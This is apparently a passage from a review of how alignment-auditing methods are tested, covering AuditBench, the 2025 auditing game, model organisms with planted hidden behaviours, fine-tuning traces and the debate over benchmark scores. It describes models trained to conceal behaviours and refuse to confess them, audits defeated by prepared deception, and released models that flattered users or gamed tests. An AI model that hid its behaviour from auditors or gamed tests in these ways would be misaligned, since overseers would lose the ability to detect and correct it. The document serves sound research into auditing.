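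"Three of four teams" also overstates the number of independent successes relative to the original plan, which had only one team with sparse autoencoders and would have given a result of two out of three. On the first day, one member of that team solved the game in 90 minutes, before most of the others had woken up, so the organisers split the team in two. The split was still informative, because the remaining members took 31 researcher-hours with the same tools. A single time for "an audit with sparse autoencoders" would have depended heavily on who did it.

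The builders also left clues by accident. They failed to remove 44 of about 70,000 training examples that contained private notes, and Team 2 came across some of these. Team 3 found its first invented document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name the text-generating models overused for fictional people. Marks and colleagues argue that neither clue changed the outcome, which is plausible, since Team 3 was about to search for more relevant terms anyway.

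A more basic limitation is that all four teams examined the same model, which did have a hidden behaviour. The game showed that an audit can succeed when the answer is stated somewhere in the training data. Its results cannot be used to estimate how often audits succeed in general, or how often they would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Why the follow-up study was not blind

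Marks and colleagues then studied eight auditing techniques on the same model, this time knowing the answer. One was a simple search of the training data by meaning. For some queries, it surfaced the same documents as the sparse autoencoders, and the researchers concluded that it could have replaced them in Team 1's solution. The blind result alone could therefore have given the sparse autoencoders too much credit.

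But the researchers chose those queries after they knew what the documents said. Searching for "Python" and "CamelCase" works well for someone who knows that one invented preference concerns variable names in Python code, but a blind auditor might never try it. Marks and colleagues say they sometimes had to guess whether a technique would have helped such an auditor. The study is therefore good evidence that the information could be found, but weaker evidence that a blind auditor would have found it. Freezing a list of queries before the builder chose the behaviour would have tested both claims.

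### Auditors with hints

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave auditors two similar models, only one of which had an undesirable behaviour. They had to say which model it was and what was wrong with it. The builders also supplied hints over six rounds, to imitate the reports users might make about a faulty model.

In the first round, a red triangle in the corner of a picture made an image classifier answer "truck". One audit method altered pictures slightly to provoke errors and compared the effect on the two models. It identified the faulty model 82% of the time, and 100% of the time when a hint let the auditors focus on trucks, but it never recovered the triangle. Reporting "100% accuracy" would therefore be badly misleading about the method's ability to discover the hidden behaviour, although it did detect which model was faulty. Another method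 picked the right model in 11 of 15 pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, and the auditors had tried several methods, which made a chance success more likely.

The hints did not always help. In a later round, the builders trained a language model to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. They suggested that the auditors ask for stories about people with cancer. The faulty model did tend to give these stories happy endings, but the auditors still failed to work out what it had learned. They could see at once, though, that only one of the two models had extra fine-tuning components, so a program that just listed each model's parts could have picked out the faulty one.

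Hints are realistic if an audit begins with a complaint, but the score then measures how well auditors follow up a complaint, not how well they search without one. Results with and without hints should be reported separately. Auditors in the game also knew that exactly one model in each pair was faulty, so they could rule out that neither was faulty.

### AuditBench's models and agent

Human auditors can't audit the same model blind twice, because they remember the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones, which made it practical to audit 56 models with 13 different sets of tools.

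The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released language model, and made four versions for each of the 14 behaviours. Two versions learned the behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. The researchers then trained all four not to confess to the behaviour. In each pair, one version imitated answers that kept the secret. The other also learned from confessions labelled as bad examples, using a method called KTO, and this made it more secretive.

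The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most of the 13 set-ups it has one other tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the agent's ten guesses, with instructions to reject vague ones and accept only those that capture the core of the behaviour.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
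| User sampling, with prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts written by another model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. Steering directly alters the model's internal activity.

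These scores are suitable for comparing tools, but an auditor could not expect the same rates in practice. The agent is told that the model has a planted behaviour, and it is not penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten. Running the same agent on the original Llama would show how often it reports convincing faults when nothing has been planted. Having it make ten guesses without access to a model would show how much of the 35.5% comes from naming common faults such as flattery.

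### Training methods changed the results

The best tool, text completion with prompts from another model, leads mainly because of its results on the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. Its overall score was 58.0%, and each of the four kinds of model makes up a quarter of the total, so it averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations.

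This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when asked to continue a document, so the tool suits the way the builders planted the behaviour. If *AuditBench* had contained only document-trained models, the tool would have appeared to solve most of the problem. Nobody knows which training method best resembles how future models might acquire hidden behaviours, so the two averages are more informative than the 58.0%.

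Tools that read or alter internal activity showed a similar pattern. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with none, and no tool improved its score by more than 2.1 points.

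### Good evidence that agents did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without having an agent investigate. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts, gave the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked it for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate judge checked whether individual outputs pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well in these tests gave the agent little help, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

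One cause was that agents ignored the tool. In two thirds of the runs where they had to write their own prompts for text completion, they never used it. This explains why the technique was much more successful when another model wrote the prompts.

Tools could also distract the agent. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it found a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it followed Petri's leads and explored less on its own. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem, since they often admitted to faults they did not have.

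Sometimes agents saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became far more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

A tool's score in *AuditBench* therefore measures the tool together with Claude Haiku 4.5 and its instructions. A more capable agent might change the ranking. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can also depend on the material it receives, such as a codebase or transcripts from a related benchmark. Anyone freezing an audit needs to freeze this material along with the prompts.

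### Do the main scores include the development models?

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on twelve models covering six behaviours. Each behaviour had one model trained on conversations and one trained on documents, both with the weaker secrecy training. The main scores almost certainly include these twelve models. At 16 runs per model, each set of tools had 896 runs on all 56 models, or 704 without the twelve. Scores of 53.2% and 30.9% correspond to 477 and 277 successes in 896 runs, but no whole number of successes in 704 runs rounds to either score.

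The researchers chart results for individual models but give no separate total for the other 44. The published totals still limit how much the overlap could have affected the results. Even if the best tool had succeeded in all 192 runs on development models, it would have scored about 47% on the rest. A 20-point advantage on the development models would have added only about four points to its overall score.

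The tool's lead over ordinary chat can't come entirely from the development models either. The tool had 520 successes and ordinary chat had 318, a difference of 202. With ordinary chat, the agent missed the animal-welfare behaviour in only four of 64 runs. Half of those 64 runs were on development models, so it must have succeeded in at least 28 of the 192 development runs. The tool could therefore have had at most 164 more successes than ordinary chat on the development models, and at least 38 of the extra successes must have come from the other 44 models. That is a lead of at least about five percentage points on those models. The real lead is probably much larger, but we can't establish that from the totals alone.

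Removing the twelve development models would still leave twelve that were trained with KTO to have the same six behaviours. Only 32 models, covering eight other behaviours, are fully unseen. A separate score for those 32 would be the most useful addition to the published results.

The overlap also affects the examples that Sheshadri and colleagues chose to illustrate their tools. Sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, which was one of the development models. User sampling did better on a behaviour outside the development set, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, but with user sampling and prompts from another model it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

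Tuning on the development models did not guarantee a good result, even with the overlap. The researchers used those models to set the strength of honesty steering, choosing a value at which its output gave good evidence and stayed coherent. Steering still had the lowest score in the table. This was due less to overfitting than to the tuning test, which checked the tool's output but did not predict whether an agent could use it.

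### Checking the planted behaviours

Faults in the models being audited can make an audit a less reliable test. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from an earlier set of models and found 2,240 in which the reply ran on into an invented user message. Of these, 2,235 came from models with KTO training. They traced the fault to errors in the training data, corrected them, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed it, an auditor could have learned to recognise KTO models by a fault unrelated to their hidden behaviours.

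All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The evidence is weaker for the versions that the team built on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered check of 13 of these, in which seven clearly showed the stated behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues used only those seven to test their own method, which measures how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour from examples. The choice is reasonable, but it probably also removed some of the subtler cases. The method separated all seven from ordinary Qwen, but this is little evidence of how well it would work on models whose behaviour is faint.

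Planted models can be too easy in other ways, partly because narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that reveal its subject. They are also rarely built to defeat a particular audit. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* that audits do worse when someone has prepared the target with knowledge of the auditing method.

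## Does success on planted cases carry over to flaws nobody planted?

A builder plants a trigger by writing thousands of training examples in a similar style and training the network on them last. If these steps leave a trace in the network beyond its response to the trigger phrase, a trigger finder could do well by detecting that trace, without any general ability to find hidden behaviour. Building twenty new networks the same way after the finder is frozen would not reveal the problem, because they would carry the same trace. The finder might then miss a fault that a network picked up during ordinary training.

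### When the variances give the answer away

This problem has already come up in causal discovery, where methods use measurements of several variables, such as the levels of different proteins in a cell, to infer which ones affect which. Researchers rarely know the true answer for real data, so they often test methods on simulated data. A program draws a random diagram of arrows between variables, picks a random strength for each arrow, and generates measurements that follow the diagram.

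Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that these programs often reveal the direction of the arrows by accident. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of arrows with no loops.) Variance, which measures how widely a variable's values spread, indicates the direction because it tends to grow along the arrows. An effect inherits variation from its causes and adds some of its own.

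Suppose A affects B, and B affects C. A is random noise with a variance of 1. B equals A plus new noise with a variance of 1, and C equals B plus new noise with a variance of 1. Then

$$\text{Var}(A) = 1, \qquad \text{Var}(B) = 1 + 1 = 2, \qquad \text{Var}(C) = 2 + 1 = 3.$$

Sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order. But if someone records C in units ten times as large, its values shrink tenfold and its variance a hundredfold, to 0.03. Sorting now puts C first, although the causes haven't changed. Standardising the data, which rescales every variable to a variance of 1, removes this clue.

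A method can use the clue without its developers intending it. NOTEARS, a popular method, searches for the arrows that give the smallest squared prediction error. With an arrow from A to B, the error is the variance of A, which nothing predicts, plus the part of B's variance that A can't predict, or $1 + 1 = 2$. With the arrow reversed, the error is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$, so NOTEARS would choose the correct direction. If someone multiplies A by ten, the errors become $100 + 1 = 101$ and $2 + 50 = 52$, and NOTEARS would choose the wrong direction.

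To measure how closely the variances track causal order, Reisach and colleagues calculated the share of causal paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. The share would be 0.5 by chance, and it averaged above 0.94 in their simulations. They also wrote a simple program that sorts the variables by variance and then uses regression to choose each variable's causes from the variables before it. On raw simulated data, it did as well as NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM. After standardisation, NOTEARS did far worse and the simple program did no better than one that used a random order. On a real set of protein measurements, the share was only 0.57, and neither kind of method was consistently better.

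This could have happened without overfitting. If a developer had frozen NOTEARS and tested it on a thousand new simulated diagrams, it would still have done well, because the same program would have produced the same clue in all of them.

The scale of the data can carry real information about causes, so using variance isn't always a mistake. But it is hard to know when scale is informative, even if all the variables share a unit. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both are distances in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

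Removing one clue can also leave others. In the example with A, B and C, standardising makes all the variances equal, but the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C. Correlations tend to rise along such chains, so a rule that picks the direction in which they rise will beat chance. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a related pattern in how much of each variable's variance is explainable. The share explained by a variable's causes is zero for A, a half for B and two thirds for C, whatever the units. An algorithm based on this pattern recovered simulated structures equally well from raw, standardised and rescaled data.

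### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a comparable clue in language models. They studied 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine or finance. Another six gave hints about a secret word in a game. The last had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

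The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's internal activity at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged over all $N$ texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right),$$

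where $h_{i,j}$ is the activity at token $j$ of text $i$. If fine-tuning affected only the planted behaviour, the average difference on unrelated text should say little about that behaviour.

The difference often revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers converted it into words, between 20% and 80% of the top twenty were relevant to that subject, depending on the model. They also added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model began to write about a cosy cat coffee. A model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

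To check that they weren't reading too much into these results, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent that did not know what the model had learned. Another language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general topic, and higher grades required details.

| Information given to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
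|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, fifty questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly helped, but the claim that they made the agent over thirty times better at finding details is less meaningful, because it appears to compare 30% with a baseline of 1%. The agent also had access to the original model, which an auditor may not have. For models with false facts, however, the method worked about as well when the researchers replaced the original with a version from before chat training, even though the difference then included everything the model had learned in that training.

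Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activity that lay along the difference with the original model's activity. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as the explanation implies. The third became slightly worse, though replacing other parts of its activity also did some harm. Chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace.

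If a single repeated topic causes the trace, mixing in other text should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary texts. Even 4,000 weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also absorbed the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, whose trace disappeared almost at once. The trace may therefore have faded partly because there was less planted behaviour to find.

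### The model organism lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these two explanations by comparing models that show the same behaviour about equally often. They trained 61 model organisms from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless behaviours. One group stated false facts about baking cakes, another favoured Italian food in conversations about food, and the third brought up submarines in conversations about the military.

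The researchers planted each behaviour in seven ways. In six of them, they trained a finished model on example conversations, documents that reflect the behaviour, or pairs of answers with the preferred one marked (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, which they call integrated training, they edited the preference data from the model's own original training and reran that stage, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else.

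They then measured how often each model showed its behaviour on prompts that should elicit it, and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the rates matched. On new prompts, nearly all the models in a family were within six percentage points of the one with integrated training. On average, the behaviour appeared in only 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers also had a language model try to guess the behaviour from ordinary outputs. It did fairly well on OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so they left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

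Finally, they used the trained models as teachers for 96 more models. Each of these students started from the other base model and learned from a teacher's answers, a process called distillation. Some teachers were models that followed a written instruction to show the behaviour. The researchers excluded one student because it produced incoherent text.

They tried four techniques for finding the behaviours, normally comparing each model with its original version:

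| Technique | How it works | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A language model answers questions about another model's internal activity | Large differences between training methods. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest accuracy in essentially every family. Distilled students scored well below the trained models as a whole |
| Steering | Adds the activation difference to the model and has an investigator read the output | Integrated training again scored lowest or second lowest. Too few successes to judge the effect of mixing |
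| Logit lens | Converts the activation difference directly into word scores | Many scores no better than noise. Integrated training did not make the Italian-food behaviour harder to find |
| Jacobian lens | A logit lens corrected for changes between layers | Similar to the logit lens, partly because the two are identical at the last layer |

The activation oracle, which the researchers tested most widely, recovered the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the trained models but only 16.3% on students of trained teachers. Students scored lower than trained models in every family and for both base models. Accuracy was 28.9% for students whose teachers learned from example conversations, 21.7% for those whose teachers learned from documents, and 6.0% for those whose teachers learned from preference pairs after ordinary training. That last figure compares with 10.8% for the integrated models themselves.

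Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on unnatural text makes a behaviour easier to find. A student model is trained only on the teacher's ordinary answers instead of that text, so it can learn the behaviour without the unnatural style. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Most other patterns did not hold across families. The ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the technique and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which had worked well for Minder and colleagues, made the activation oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two, and made almost no difference in the other four. Submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to interpret than those trained on data adapted from elsewhere.

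Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which is some evidence that the other differences aren't just noise from training. But the researchers checked this only on the cake models, where most techniques scored too close to zero for their scores to vary much.

It is also hard to tell why the families disagreed. The integrated data for each behaviour came from a different process: new preference pairs for the cakes, rewritten answers for Italian food, and outside data for the submarines. The data's source affects the results, so a difference between two families may be due to the data, the behaviour, or both.

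The two base models have only about a billion parameters, probably too few for something as sophisticated as strategic deception, and a planted behaviour such as liking lasagne doesn't need auditing in practice. In larger models, a planted behaviour may be better hidden or more clearly represented. Minder and colleagues found traces in models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the traces aren't limited to tiny models. The variation between training methods probably isn't either, since *AuditBench* found large differences between methods in models with 70 billion parameters, although it didn't match how often the behaviours appeared.

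A harder case isn't necessarily more realistic. Integrated training resembles the way a fault might arise, but the researchers still chose the behaviour and wrote or edited data to produce it. Their study shows that a technique's score can change greatly with the planting method, but it can't show which score to believe because it doesn't include an unplanted fault for comparison.

### Should a score guide the field?

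Researchers disagree about whether such scores should guide research at all. Sam Marks, who led the 2025 auditing game, argued in August of that year that they should. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise the success rate of AI auditing agents on a standard set of test models. People who design network architectures or learning algorithms already have measures like this, so they can tell whether an idea works. Marks writes that without one, new researchers don't know what to work on, and the field relies too much on the opinions of a few leading figures.

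For example, someone who compares models before and after training might say they want to find out how two models differ. Marks would have them give their tool to an agent and measure whether the agent gets better at a particular task, such as discovering that a model trained on insecure code has become harmful in other ways. Researchers could then compare tools that they now evaluate on separate, custom-made tests.

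Marks acknowledges that the test models weren't yet good enough for this. He and his colleagues had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, so they used it both to develop their agent and to test it, which he calls "a massive no-no". He estimates that making that model took 8 to 12 person-months, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3. He also worries that if all the evidence comes from model organisms, the field may develop techniques that work only on them.

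Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disagreed strongly in the comments on Marks's post. He thinks the most important science produces new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones with a measure chosen in advance. Before Darwin, listing the problems that evolution would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. Physicists after Galileo would have had no idea which number to improve in order to make later discoveries. Ngo also thinks a bad measure is worse than none, because it distracts people from trying to understand the problem. He thinks it is appropriate for new researchers to be confused, because the field is confusing.

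Marks replied that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem that nobody else can. Nuclear physicists did this in 1945 when they produced a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He accepted that new concepts can make old problems irrelevant, and that a bad measure is worse than none. But he said he had thought a lot about the one specific measure he was proposing, and that Ngo had not explained what was wrong with it.

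Two other commenters came closer to doing so. Ryan Greenblatt's main concern was that test models may be very different from the dangerous models that audits are meant to catch. The models of the time were bad at hiding their aims, which made simple questioning unusually effective. Fabien Roger thought that building good test models was the hard part and that agents mattered less. He expected most techniques to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given model, so an increase from 50% to 60% would matter much less than clearly solving a case where everything else had failed. Marks agreed that good test models are hard to build, but said that agents make audits repeatable, which is necessary for measuring progress.

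The results from Szablewski and colleagues raise a specific objection of the kind Marks asked for. On a benchmark of only their trained models, the activation oracle would score about 41%. If half the models were distilled students, it would score about 29%. Neither number is the technique's true success rate, and researchers who tracked only the overall score could mistake a change in the mix of models for progress. This is a good reason to publish separate scores for each planting method, but it doesn't show that measuring success is a bad idea.

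Ngo's objection is harder to answer with better test models. If a benchmark counts recovered trigger phrases, a researcher who discovers a new kind of fault that no phrase sets off will score nothing for it until somebody builds new cases. Marks expects the test models to change as AI develops. His measure therefore seems useful for comparing ways to find faults that people can already describe, but someone still has to notice the faults that nobody has described yet. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum essay, similarly criticises the use of proxy tasks to measure progress in interpretability and tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

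### Brain science on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested discovery methods on a system with a known answer that nobody had planted for the test. The system was the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand it completely, from the individual transistors to the instructions it carries out. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of the chip and studied it as neuroscientists study a brain.

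First, they disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the games still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. Those 186 transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, and the effect would probably not carry over to other games. But a neuroscientist might conclude from this result that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

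Some transistors also responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as some brain cells respond to features of an image. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting that brightness. Another method is meant to identify which parts of a system influence which others by checking whether past activity in one part helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But for Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

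A method that reduces the chip's activity to six main patterns recovered the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, both of which are real parts of how the chip works. But no analysis came close to the explanation an engineering student would learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

Jonas and Kording admit that a brain is very different from a chip. They also recorded only the start of each game, and they judged for themselves what counts as understanding, without setting a criterion in advance. Still, the chip should have been easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness, and no limit on what an experimenter can record. They recommend testing methods on systems like the chip before trusting those methods on the brain, but warn against overfitting to such systems.

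The same idea appeals to interpretability researchers. Testing methods on networks with known answers would reduce the many doubts about those methods to one practical task, building networks that are realistic enough. But a network trained realistically may not learn the intended algorithm, which leaves the answer uncertain. Forcing the network to learn that algorithm, as InterpBench does, makes the answer known but may make the network unrealistic. Better training methods could reduce this conflict, but until they do, a high score on known-answer networks can't replace ordinary scientific checks such as controls and attempts to disprove an explanation.

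Planted cases are more useful for rejecting a method than for approving it. If developers claim their trigger finder works on any language model, but it fails to find simple planted phrases, they need to explain why. If it finds them, it may still have relied on something that only models with planted triggers have.

### Evidence that a method transfers

Planting flaws by several unrelated methods would be the first way to get better evidence. The developers could build their finder using networks trained on example conversations and documents, freeze it, and then test it on networks made by distillation or integrated training. The builder should match how often the planted behaviour appears across methods, as Szablewski and colleagues did, and publish a separate score for each method. A finder that fails only on networks made by distillation might depend on the style of the training text,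 and an average score would hide that failure.

Adding planting methods provides more independent evidence than adding networks made by the same methods. If results for networks made by the same method have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula for related cases, twenty networks are equivalent to only about two independent cases when they all come from one method. They are equivalent to about seven when five come from each of four methods, and about thirteen when two come from each of ten.

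The builder can also test for traces of planting. One control is a network fine-tuned on a narrow but harmless subject, such as gardening, with nothing hidden in it. If the finder reports a hidden behaviour there, it is probably reacting to the fine-tuning. Another check is modelled on the sorting program of Reisach and colleagues. The builder writes a simple program that uses only activation differences on unrelated text and runs it on the same networks as the finder. If it does as well as the finder, the test has mostly measured how visible the planting was.

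Flaws that arose in ordinary training would make a more convincing test, because they carry no traces of having been planted. Marks suggests using commercial models whose faults were discovered after release. Examples are a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without doing what the user wanted. If an auditing method had been available before release, it should have found these faults.

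This test has its own problems. Those faults became well known, so an agent built on a recent language model may have learned about them in training, just as Claude had learned the Mary-and-John circuit. The agent's developers will certainly know about them. Faults that users noticed in conversation are also likely to be easier to find than ones that a model hides. Finally, nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so if an auditor reports an unlisted one, it could be a false alarm or a discovery.

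Testing predictions against flaws reported later would avoid the leak. On the day a new model is released, a team could run its frozen method on it and publish a hash of the predictions, then reveal them a year later, after users and other researchers have reported what they found. Vague predictions such as "it sometimes flatters users" would be true of almost any chatbot, so the team should also score each set of predictions against other models and count only how much better it fits the right one.

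Some predictions can be tested in less than a year. If a finder reports that a certain phrase makes a model misbehave, anyone can add the phrase to new prompts, add other rare phrases to the same prompts, and compare the results. Marks similarly says that most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, and that testing it is fairly easy. A finder that repeatedly produced confirmed phrases in models nobody had tampered with would have shown that it can find real faults. Researchers would still need cases with known answers to measure how many faults it had missed.
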